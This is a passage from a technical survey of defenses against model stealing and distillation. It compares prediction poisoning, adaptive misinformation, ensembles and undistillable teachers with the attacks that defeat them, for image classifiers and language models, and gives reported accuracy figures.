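| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 64.5% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 57.4% | 55.9% |
| CUB200 | 81.4% | 59.7% | 50.4% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

GRAD² is better than MAD in every row, by 0.4 to 6 points. But a student with 83.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 still has a DE ratio of 0.92, no better than label-only answers achieved against the random-shape attack in the previous section. Small budgets had very little effect. With an average $\ell_1$ distance of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 student still reached 90.5% accuracy under GRAD².

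These figures also depend on the generous assumption that the provider can train the proxy on the attacker's queries, which requires knowing which queries are the attacker's and having all of them before answering any. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this requirement impractical and object to the extra computation. Their method needs no proxy and applies the reverse-sigmoid change only when the teacher's top probability passes a threshold. They report that it answers 37 times faster than the leading defenses.

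The direction $z$ does not have to reduce the student's accuracy. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the defender full access to the student, the defender could steer it to give a chosen answer for one secret image, which would let a provider recognize a stolen copy.

### Students that discard the scores

An attacker who suspects poisoned scores can keep only the top label of each answer. If the defense never changes that label, the attacker gets the same information as from an API that returns only labels. Orekondy and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 against MAD-argmax and reverse sigmoid, and at best the student matched its undefended accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' test on the same data set, a label-only student with 19,200 queries agreed with the teacher 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a student trained on the perturbed scores. A student of the undefended teacher reached 78% with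 4,800 queries, so the defense made the attacker use four times as many queries.

A defense that preserves the top label can lower a student's accuracy by at most the amount the probabilities added, because the student can discard them and train on the labels alone. That amount varies greatly with the task. Orekondy and colleagues found that, without a defense, discarding the probabilities lowered the student's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 points on CUB200. CUB200 has 200 bird species, many of them alike, so the probabilities on the wrong answers carry much of what the student needs to learn.

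Plain MAD may change the top label, so training a student on labels alone worked less well against it. On CIFAR-10, the label-only student remained 9 points below its undefended accuracy. This protection comes from wrong labels, which customers can also receive when the teacher has low confidence on their images. The wrong labels probably hurt the attacker more than most customers, because the teacher has low confidence more often on the attacker's photographs, which come from an unrelated collection, than on the images it was built for.

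Mazeika and colleagues tested GRAD² on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against students trained only on labels. These students started with a higher error, but their error rose less as the perturbation budget grew. The researchers concluded that the defense remained strong in most settings.

### Learning to undo the perturbation

Distorting the scores makes them less useful to legitimate users and does little to stop an attacker who can recover the originals. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) pointed out in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* that poisoned predictions stay correlated with the true ones. This happens in the example because the mixing formula returns a vector that is still mostly the true prediction.

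D-DAE, a 2023 attack on these defenses, has two steps, according to the summary in *QUEEN* (2024). The attacker first uses a set of classifiers to identify which defense the provider is using, then trains a generative network to turn perturbed probabilities back into clean ones. To get training examples of both, the attacker trains small "shadow" models and applies the suspected defense to their outputs.

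Lee and colleagues had already tried something similar against reverse sigmoid, with a small network trained on 16,670 pairs of true and perturbed outputs from the teacher itself. It recovered some of the lost information, but the resulting student agreed with the teacher only 22% of the time. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with D-DAE in *ModelGuard*. They limited the defenses to an $\ell_1$ distance of about 1.0, with no change to the top label, and attacked with 50,000 queries. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, a student trained on undefended outputs reached 83.0%. Reverse sigmoid reduced a passive student to 76.9%, and D-DAE brought it back to 80.8%. MAD reduced the passive student further, to 66.2%, but D-DAE brought it back to 80.2%. Training on labels alone gave 72.5%.

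Tang and colleagues' milder settings probably account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues allowed changes so large that many true vectors led to nearly the same output, and a repair network can't recover the original from that. Customers would be unlikely to accept scores that distorted, so Tang and colleagues' budget is more relevant.

Tang and colleagues also built a more powerful repair method, the Bayes attack. The attacker applies the defense to a very large number of possible probability vectors and stores each vector in a table beside its perturbed version. When the API returns a vector, the attacker looks up all the clean vectors that could have produced it and trains on their average. If the table is complete and representative, this average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Building a complete table isn't feasible, so the researchers filled it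 only with vectors close to the true answer.

The Bayes figures are an upper bound on what repair could achieve, because a real attacker does not know the true answer. That bound is close to the undefended accuracy. On Caltech256, the attack brought the student to 82.8% accuracy against both reverse sigmoid and MAD. Tang and colleagues did not test GRAD², which moves a fixed amount of probability to one class. An attacker who worked out which class had gained could often move it back.

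### Making the scores impossible to trace back

ModelGuard is Tang and colleagues' answer to these repairs. Suppose an attacker has sent $N$ queries to a classifier with $C$ classes. Let $Y$ be the true probabilities, $\tilde Y$ the returned ones and $R$ the attacker's reconstruction. Whatever method the attacker uses, the expected error obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|R-Y\|_2^2\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid\tilde Y)\Big)$$

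The conditional entropy $h(Y\mid\tilde Y)$ measures how uncertain $Y$ remains to someone who has seen $\tilde Y$. If each returned vector can come from only one true vector, the right side falls to zero and the bound guarantees nothing, however strange the returned vector looks. A defender should therefore map many true vectors to the same output, which is a form of lossy compression. ModelGuard-S, the version that Tang and colleagues adopted, replaces each prediction with one from a short list.

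The API keeps a separate list of predictions for each class, so the top label never changes. When a new prediction arrives, the API returns the first entry on its class's list whose distance from it is within the budget. If there is none, the API returns the new prediction unchanged and adds it to the end of the list. Suppose the budget is 0.2 and the first prediction for class 1 is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), which goes on the list. The next is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), at a distance of 0.10, so the API returns (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) again. A third prediction, (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), is 0.40 away, so it becomes the second entry.

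Returning the first match gives the same image the same answer every time. Returning the nearest entry would seem more accurate, but the nearest entry can change as the list grows. An attacker who repeated an old query and got a new answer would then learn that the true vector lay near the border between the two answers.

Tang and colleagues tested ModelGuard-S against seven attacks, again with a maximum distance of 1.0. The last two columns give the student's accuracy under whichever attack worked best. All students in the table trained on answers to 50,000 photographs from an unrelated collection.

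| Data set | Teacher | No defense, passive | MAD, passive | MAD, D-DAE | MAD, Bayes | ModelGuard-S, best attack | Labels only, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.3% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

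MAD looks like the better defense against a passive student on three of the four data sets, but ModelGuard-S is better on all four if the student repairs the scores. The results for the two kinds of student differ most on Caltech256 and CUB200, where a student can learn the most from the probabilities. The contrast is even sharper for a second variant, ModelGuard-W, which assumes that the attacker trains on the scores as returned. On CUB200 it held a passive student to 32.1%, the lowest figure of any defense, but the Bayes attack raised that to 67.7%.

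ModelGuard-S gives about the same protection as returning only labels. The best attack on a label-only API was often the Smoothing Attack, which *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) cites as a way to recover clean scores. The attacker queries the API with several altered copies of each image and averages the returned hard labels into a rough soft label.

Tang and colleagues present the scores that ModelGuard-S still returns as its advantage over labels alone, since the largest $\ell_1$ change is 1.0 instead of almost 2. But a change of 1.0 lets the API move half of the total probability. It could raise a confidence of 0.55 to 0.95 with a change of only 0.8. A customer who automates every decision above 0.8 confidence would then act on a prediction with a true confidence of 0.55. With labels alone, the customer would at least know that the confidence is missing.

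The ranking also depends on how many images the attacker has. Tang and colleagues repeated the tests with an attacker who starts from 1,000 images and generates the rest by altering them. On Caltech256, this attacker's student reached 63.2% without a defense. With the best attack, it reached 36.3% against MAD, 43.3% against ModelGuard-S and 32.0% against an API that returned only labels. MAD, the older defense, therefore limited the student more than ModelGuard-S, the one with the guarantee.

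## Adaptive misinformation: wrong answers to unusual queries

Most of the defenses in the previous section distort every customer's scores. Kariyappa and Qureshi noticed that queries can reveal an attacker. Someone who wants to copy a dog-breed classifier may have few dog photographs, and so sends other pictures, such as cats or synthetic images. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defense, adaptive misinformation, returns the teacher's unaltered answers to queries that resemble its training data and wrong answers to the rest.

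### How the API decides when to lie

The provider first needs a measure of how unusual an input is. Kariyappa and Qureshi use the teacher's highest class probability, $y_{\max}$, because a classifier is usually more confident about inputs like its training images than about others. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary test images mostly got high values, and queries from two standard attacks got lower ones. They widen the gap with outlier exposure, which trains the teacher to spread its probability evenly over the classes on unrelated images. This training probably gives some protection by itself, since nearly even scores teach a student very little.

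The provider then trains a second network, the misinformation model $\hat f$, to be wrong. It sees the teacher's training images with their correct classes $c$, and training minimizes

$$-\log\big(1-\hat f(x)_c\big)$$

which is smallest when the network gives the correct class no probability at all. The API returns a mixture of the teacher's output $f(x)$ and the misinformation model's:

$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

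The threshold $\tau$ separates usual from unusual inputs, and $\nu$ sets how sharply the API switches between the two networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and a threshold of 0.7. For an ordinary photograph, the teacher computes 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The exponent is $1000\times 0.2=200$, so $\alpha$ is practically 0 and the API returns the exact scores. For a photograph of something absent from the teacher's training data, the teacher computes 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The exponent is −250, so $\alpha$ is practically 1 and the API returns the misinformation model's output, say 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. The $\ell_1$ distance from the true scores is 1.40, and a student trained on this answer learns to assign the picture to class 3. Mixtures of the two outputs are rare, because the misinformation model's weight falls from 0.27 at a top probability of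 0.701 to below 0.01 at 0.705.

Running both networks less than doubles the computation per query, and takes far less computation than MAD, the prediction-poisoning method that changes the direction of the student's training updates. The false answers also lack the information about the true prediction that remains in MAD's answers. When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased MAD's perturbation until the teacher's accuracy fell to zero, the students on two data sets still reached almost 50% accuracy.

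### Results against prediction poisoning

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested four image classifiers as teachers. Without a defense, the teachers reached accuracies of 99.4% on MNIST, 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on Flowers-17 (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). The attacker used Knockoff Nets with up to 50,000 queries drawn from other datasets. For example, the MNIST attacker sent handwritten letters instead of digits.

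At the same teacher accuracy, students were less accurate against adaptive misinformation than against MAD on all four data sets. The gap was widest on Flowers-17, where, with the teacher at about 91%, the student reached 63.6% against MAD and 14.3% against adaptive misinformation. Guessing would give about 6%.

That result is impressive, but the defense lowered the teacher's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report that the defense can lower a student's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. These figures and the Flowers-17 comparison come from different settings, which a reader could easily miss.

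The advantage shrank against an attacker who had 150 real images from the teacher's task. This attacker trains a rough student, alters each image in the direction that most increases the student's error, asks the API to label the results, and repeats. When the student trained on labels alone, adaptive misinformation did about as well as MAD or slightly better.

### An ensemble that disagrees about unusual inputs

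Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, replaced the lying model with several honest ones that contradict each other. Their defense, EDM, trains five classifiers together. On the teacher's own data, all five learn the correct classes. On unrelated images, an extra penalty pushes their answers apart:

$$\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\tilde y_a,\tilde y_b)\big)$$

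Here $\tilde y_a$ and $\tilde y_b$ are the probability vectors that two of the models give for the same image. Their cosine is 1 when the vectors are identical and 0 when no class gets probability from both models.

Only one of the five models answers each query. The provider chooses it by running the image through a small network trained on a secret, unrelated task, such as reading house numbers, and converting the output into a number from 1 to 5. The choice looks arbitrary to the attacker, but a slightly altered copy of an image usually goes to the same model. All five models give much the same answer to a customer's ordinary image, but an attacker who sends images unrelated to the models' task may get contradictory answers for two similar ones, which prevents the student from learning a sensible boundary between the classes.

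Kariyappa and colleagues compared the two defenses at settings that barely reduced the teacher's accuracy. The EDM teacher's accuracy was within half a percentage point of an ordinary model's on every data set. The table gives the accuracy of Knockoff Nets students.

| Data set | No defense | Adaptive misinformation | EDM | EDM, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
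| Fashion-MNIST | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

With this small loss of accuracy for customers, adaptive misinformation still works well on Flowers-17 but lowers the CIFAR-100 student's accuracy by only 2 points. This is probably because a teacher with 75% accuracy over 100 classes is often unsure about ordinary images too, so the provider has to set a low confidence threshold to avoid giving customers deliberately wrong answers.

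The last column shows results for an attacker who knows about EDM and averages the answers to five altered copies of each picture, as in the Smoothing Attack, hoping that different models answered them. The attack takes five times as many queries. It recovered most of the student's lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and more than half on MNIST and Flowers-17. It made the student worse on CIFAR-10, but an attacker with even a small test set could train students with and without averaging and keep the better one.

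EDM takes five times as much training and storage as one model. Answering a query takes almost the same amount of computation as with one model, because the selecting network adds only about 2.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Do copiers lack suitable data?

Both defenses depend on the attacker not having inputs that resemble the teacher's real task. Attackers usually lack labels, which is why they query the API, but unlabeled inputs are much easier to get. For example, an attacker can download thousands of flower photographs without knowing the species.

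On Fashion-MNIST without a defense, the Knockoff Nets student, which queried with handwritten digits, reached 34.8% accuracy. An attack that started from a small set of real clothing images and altered them reached 73.3%, and EDM reduced that only to 72.3%. Real images helped less on CIFAR-10, a harder task, where the same attack stayed near 22% with or without EDM.

*Black-Box Dissector* (Wang et al., 2021) tested adaptive misinformation and MAD against an attacker who sees only labels and can make 30,000 queries. The attacker chooses the queries from 1.2 million unlabeled pictures in ImageNet, a general collection of public photographs. The attack has two parts that a plain label-only attack lacks.

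One technique recovers information about the runner-up classes. In an example from the paper, a classifier of bird species assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.136 for one species and 0.117 for another, and the API returns only the first species as the label. The attacker uses the half-trained student to estimate which part of the picture produced that label, covers a rectangle there with random pixels, and sends the picture again. If the label changes, the attacker has learned a second plausible class. If it doesn't, the student was relying on the wrong part of the picture, and training on the covered version corrects that.

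The other part, self-distillation, needs no queries. The attacker covers random patches of an unlabeled image several times, averages the student's predictions, and uses the average as a soft label for the next round of training. The soft labels help against poisoned labels because a student that trains only on hard labels tends to memorize the false ones.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. For adaptive misinformation the strength is the threshold $\tau$, and for MAD it is the budget $\epsilon$.

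| Defense and strength | Teacher | Knockoff Nets student | Black-Box Dissector student | Dissector student without self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.5 | 91.2% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 73.6% |
| Adaptive misinformation, 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% | 61.8% |
| MAD, 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
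| MAD, 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% | 76.5% |

At its strongest setting, adaptive misinformation lowered the Dissector student's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and the teacher's by 6.4, so honest users lost as much accuracy as the attacker. MAD had a worse tradeoff, lowering the teacher's accuracy by 2.1 points and the student's by 1.2. Without self-distillation, the student would have lost 17 points at the strongest adaptive misinformation setting. This suggests that the defense worked mainly by adding noise to the student's training labels, and that self-distillation, a training method designed for noisy labels, removes most of the effect.

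This result calls for caution because it covers only one data set, CIFAR-10, which has just ten classes. ImageNet contains many pictures from some of those classes, such as dogs, birds and ships, but this overlap is realistic because someone copying a commercial classifier would also look for pictures close to its subject. Wang and colleagues describe the detector only as a threshold on the teacher's top probability, so they may have left out outlier exposure, which might have helped the teacher catch more of the queries.

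Adaptive misinformation returns exact scores for queries near the center of a class, which helps an attacker who does have realistic inputs. *QUEEN* found that training on images close to the typical example of their class produced a better classifier than training on images far from it, so its defense treats queries near the center as the most revealing.

The assumption looks even weaker for language models, where a distiller's individual queries can look just like a customer's.

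### Which honest users get wrong answers

An input can get a low top probability because it is foreign to the task or because it is difficult. A blurred photograph, a rare subspecies or a picture of both a cat and a dog can all fall below the threshold. The customer who sent the cat and dog would have been well served by "cat 0.55, dog 0.43" but instead gets a confident "ship". Some of these customers would have got a wrong answer anyway, since *QUEEN* notes that the test images a classifier gets wrong tend to lie far from the center of any class. But the 6.4 points that the CIFAR-10 teacher lost at the strongest setting are answers that would have been right without the defense.

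Kariyappa and Qureshi describe this as a trade-off that the provider controls through the threshold. They measure the loss of accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images, which leaves out honest customers whose data differs from the provider's. A hospital may photograph skin lesions with a different camera, or treat patients whose skin tone was scarce in the training data. Suppose such a hospital sends 1% of all queries, and the API replaces half of the hospital's correct answers with false ones. The teacher's overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which is within the loss that Kariyappa and Qureshi call minimal, but the hospital gets false answers to half its queries. EDM creates the same problem without deliberately returning false answers, because the hospital's answer depends on which of five disagreeing models replies.

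MAD distorts everyone's scores, while adaptive misinformation gives most customers exact scores and a few customers wrong labels. Adaptive misinformation is better for a service that sorts holiday photographs but much worse for one whose users act on individual answers, especially because the affected users can't tell that their labels are wrong.

The provider can't easily warn honest customers about the false answers either. Kariyappa and Qureshi consider an attacker who trains only on high-confidence answers, assuming these came from the real teacher. They propose sharpening the misinformation model's probabilities, or flattening the teacher's, until the two look alike. This would keep both the attacker and a careful customer from filtering out the false answers.

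Such detectors usually flag strange inputs for a person to examine. A provider could likewise return "unsure" instead of a false label. The attacker could drop those queries, but would still have paid for them and would have fewer examples to train on. Customers with unusual inputs would get no answer, but they would know to ask someone else. Given how little the false labels hurt the Dissector student, the provider might not lose much protection by returning "unsure" instead.

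## Teachers trained to resist distillation

Most of the defenses described so far alter an answer after the teacher has computed it. A provider can instead train the teacher so that its own scores make poor training data. This requires extra training once, and answering a query then takes about as much compute as before.

### The Nasty Teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, introduced a model of this kind for image classification and called it a Nasty Teacher. They train an ordinary network and freeze it, then train a second network, usually of the same architecture, to minimize

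$$-\log f(x)_c\;-\;\omega\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}\,\|\,a^{(\tau)}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

Here $f(x)_c$ is the second network's probability for the correct class, and $p^{(\tau)}$ and $a^{(\tau)}$ are the second and ordinary networks' probabilities at temperature $\tau$. The KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term trains the second network to be accurate, and the second term, because of its minus sign, trains it to produce probabilities that differ from the ordinary network's. The weight $\omega$ is between 0.004 and 0.01 in the main experiments.

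Training puts false peaks on wrong classes because the two terms use different temperatures. In the first section's example, the ordinary network gives a BMW photograph logits of 10, 3 and −2 for BMW, garbage truck and carrot. Suppose the second network's logits are 10, −2 and 5. At temperature 1, the probability of BMW falls only from 0.999 to 0.993, which raises the first term by 0.006. At temperature 4, the ordinary network's probabilities are 0.82, 0.14 and 0.04, while the second network's are 0.75, 0.04 and 0.21. The KL divergence is 0.24, which is multiplied by $\omega=0.004$ and the squared temperature, 16, so the second term lowers the loss by 0.015. This outweighs the increase in the first term, so training favors the second network, which still classifies the photograph as a BMW but rates carrot as more likely than garbage truck.

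Ma and colleagues trained students on the teacher's training images, weighting the teacher's softened scores at 0.9 and the true labels at 0.1. The table gives selected results, including those on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and teacher | Teacher, normal | Teacher, nasty | Student | Student trained alone | Taught by normal | Taught by nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
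| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 94.56% | Small CNN | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 94.56% | ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 95.39% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 77.14% | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.00% | 63.16% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 77.14% | MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 72.81% | 3.36% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.01% | 60.06% | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.74% | 58.01% | 41.84% |
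| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.01% | 60.06% | MobileNetV2 | 51.72% | 54.18% | 1.41% |

The teacher loses at most 2 points of accuracy here, and every student does worse than it would have without the teacher. But an attacker would not keep a MobileNetV2 with 3.36% accuracy. These students had the true labels, so the attacker could train on those alone and get 69.12%. The defense therefore deprives this attacker of the 3.7 points a normal teacher would have added, not the 69 points the table seems to show.

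Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who has none of the training images and uses DAFL, which trains a generator to make images that the teacher responds to strongly. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.49% to 86.15%, while the teacher's fell from 95.42% to 94.54%. On CIFAR-100, the student's fell from 71.06% to 65.67% and the teacher's from 76.97% to 76.12%. They describe this attacker as seeing only the teacher's probabilities, but training a generator this way normally requires gradients from inside the teacher, which an API doesn't return.

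### Students that learned from it anyway

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, proposed two ways around the Nasty Teacher. Their first, High-Temperature Composition, starts from the observation that a few wrong classes score almost as high as the correct one while the rest nearly vanish. The attacker softens the scores with a much higher temperature, such as 50, which shrinks the false peaks and brings back the vanished classes. This also flattens the correct class, so the attacker mixes in the true label:

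$$y_{\text{net}}=(1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{nasty}}/\tau)$$

For the BMW photograph, the probabilities at temperature 50 are 0.37 for BMW, 0.29 for garbage truck and 0.34 for carrot. With $\alpha=0.9$, the student's target becomes 0.43, 0.26 and 0.30. Carrot is now only 15% more likely than garbage truck, whereas it was almost six times as likely at temperature 4.

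Their second method, Sequence of Contrastive Models, tries to recover the information that the false peaks hide. The attacker trains a new network with the Nasty Teacher's loss, but pushes it away from the Nasty Teacher instead of from an ordinary network. The attacker then trains a third network against the second, and so on, up to four models. Each model has its own false peaks, but real similarities between classes should recur in all of them, so the attacker trains the student on their averaged outputs. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 teacher, the average's KL divergence from the original teacher was 5.8, compared with 14.6 for the Nasty Teacher alone.

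| Data set, teacher and student | Student alone | Normal teacher | Nasty Teacher | High temperature | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ShuffleNetV2 | 91.03% | 91.17% | 79.73% | 91.61% | 91.93% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 74.04% | 75.23% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.22% | 3.03% | 70.49% | 71.66% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30% | 62.02% | 24.27% | 60.80% | 61.55% |

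Jandial and colleagues report that their methods increase learning from the Nasty Teacher by up to 68.63%. That figure is the difference in percentage points between 3.03% and 71.66% in the third row. It measures recovery from a collapse, not the attacker's gain from using the teacher. Compared with training without a teacher, the attacker gained 2.76 points, most of the 3.32 that an undefended teacher would have given.

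Some of the gain from the first method may not come from the teacher. Label smoothing, an ordinary training technique that needs no teacher, moves part of the correct class's probability evenly onto all the classes. It would give a target close to 0.43, 0.26 and 0.30. Jandial and colleagues compared their students only with students trained on plain labels, so the comparison can't separate the teacher's effect from that of label smoothing.

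The sequence method requires the attacker to train several networks on labeled images, and in most of the experiments these were the same size as the teacher. Someone with the labels and computing power for that could train an ordinary ResNet-50 and distill from it without querying the provider. A less demanding version, which adds one small ShuffleNetV2 to the Nasty Teacher, brought a ShuffleNetV2 student to 72.71% accuracy on CIFAR-100, only 1.3 points above the same student trained without a teacher.

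In a test without true labels, which is more relevant to an API, a ShuffleNetV2 student reached 74.17% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the high-temperature method, compared with 64.41% under standard distillation from the Nasty Teacher.

Jandial and colleagues also used the sequence as a defense by deploying one of its later models, which have more false peaks than the first Nasty Teacher. On CIFAR-10, the ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy fell from 79.73% to 73.23%, while the teacher's fell from 94.28% to 92.99%. To check that the lower teacher accuracy wasn't responsible, they stopped a Nasty Teacher's training early, at 93.02%, and its student reached 87.81%. The false peaks therefore seem to cause the extra damage. But these students all distilled in the standard way, and Jandial and colleagues do not report how well the new teacher resists their own two attacks.

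### Removing information from the scores

A teacher can also withhold some true information instead of adding false information. *Stingy Teacher*, a 2022 paper, argued that sparse outputs, with meaningful scores for only a few classes, are enough to make distillation fail.

In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) applied a stricter test to such teachers, one that Yang and Ye had introduced in 2024. Under this test, a teacher is distillable if at least one method of distilling its scores produces a student that beats the same model trained without the teacher, using label smoothing. Otherwise, the teacher is undistillable.

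They reason that a student learns from the differences between the teacher's scores for images of the same class. One picture of a dog may look slightly like a cat and another slightly like a horse. If the teacher gave every dog the same scores, the student would learn no more than label smoothing could teach it. Conditional mutual information measures how far a teacher is from that point:

$$I(X;\hat Y\mid Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_X\,\|\,s_Y)\big]$$

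Here $q_X$ is the teacher's probability vector for image $X$, and $s_Y$ is the average vector over all images whose true class is $Y$. Suppose a class has two images, with probability vectors (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). The average is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the information is about 0.019. If the teacher gave both images the average vector, the information would be 0.

Simply minimizing this quantity isn't enough, because an attacker can raise the temperature until small differences become large, and can use a different temperature for each class. Ye and colleagues therefore penalize the largest value that any choice of temperatures within a set range could produce:

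$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_X[Y]\big]+\lambda\,\max_{\alpha}\,I\big(X;\hat Y^{\alpha[Y]}\mid Y\big)$$

where $\alpha[Y]$ is 1 divided by the temperature for class $Y$. They report that on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, no existing distillation method they tried produced a student better than label smoothing, and that the teachers were more accurate than normally trained ones. They also found that all the earlier defenses they tested, both trained teachers and perturbed scores, were distillable.

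This is stronger evidence than Ma and colleagues offered, since the training anticipates an attacker who tunes temperatures. But the failure of every tested method doesn't establish that no method works. The definition also assumes that the attacker has labeled data. Ye and colleagues argue that nobody would copy a teacher that can't beat label smoothing, because the attacker could train an equally good student without the teacher. An attacker with only unlabeled pictures can't do that, and would find an "undistillable" teacher with accurate answers very useful. The defense also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. If a clear photograph of a dog and a blurred one get the same scores, the customer can't tell which answer to check.

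### Retraining a language model's last layer

Ma and colleagues noticed that their training had mainly changed the network's final layer, while the features feeding into it looked normal. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the final layer of a language model, which converts the model's internal state into a logit for every token. The defense targets students that train on text.

The teacher first writes answers to a set of training questions, and the last layer then trains on those answers for 100 steps. At each token $t$, the loss is in effect

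$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,m_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss, which preserves the teacher's ability. The second pushes the teacher's token probabilities away from those of a frozen proxy student. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so the training disturbs the reasoning and protects the answer.

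Li and colleagues prove that students of this teacher will do worse, under the assumption that text close to the proxy's predictions teaches students well and text far from them teaches badly. This assumption is not obvious, because a teacher is useful because it writes things the student would not. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

The defended teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training used GSM8K and a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The table gives changes in percentage points on GSM8K, MATH and two commonsense tests.

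| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
| Gemma-3-1b student | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

A second teacher, Qwen3-8B, gained 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH, while its Llama students lost between 8.4 and 17.8 points and its Gemma students between 15.2 and 23.1. Students also performed worse on commonsense questions, although the defensive training used only mathematics.

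The students' losses are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues define the "original" student in two ways. In one place it is a student distilled from the undefended teacher, and in another it is the student before any distillation. A loss relative to the distilled student would show how much learning the defense prevented, while a loss relative to the undistilled student would show that training on the defended text damaged it. An attacker would notice that damage and undo it by going back to the earlier version.

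The useful range for $\lambda$ is narrow. A value of $1\times10^{-5}$ left the teacher nearly unchanged but gave modest protection, and $1\times10^{-4}$ reduced the performance of both teacher and student to near zero. Li and colleagues used $3\times10^{-5}$ and acknowledge that finding a good value takes an extensive search.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how readable the defended reasoning is. Li and colleagues describe it as typically coherent but full of uncertainty and redundant checking, and they show a rarer case that mixed languages and meaningless words before reaching the right answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to rate whether the reasoning sounded natural, and it rated between 19% and 31% of the samples unnatural, depending on the data set. They considered this a success because most samples passed. However, they give no figure for the undefended teacher, and none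 of the four percentages is possible with the stated 30 samples per data set, so the numbers are rough at best. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, reproduced the method and saw nonsensical and translated words in some of the outputs. They also list lower teacher performance among its drawbacks, though they were proposing a rival defense.

Li and colleagues did not test an adaptive student, such as one whose owner discards garbled traces. They suggest that the protection would survive if the provider released the model's weights, but anyone with the weights could retrain the last layer again. Because the defense changes only one small layer, an API provider can switch between the normal and defended versions without reloading the rest of the model.

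### Transforming a language model's logits

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, defend against students that train on a language model's full set of logits. They leave the teacher frozen and multiply its logit vector $Z$ by a learned matrix:

$$Z'=(E+AB)\,Z$$

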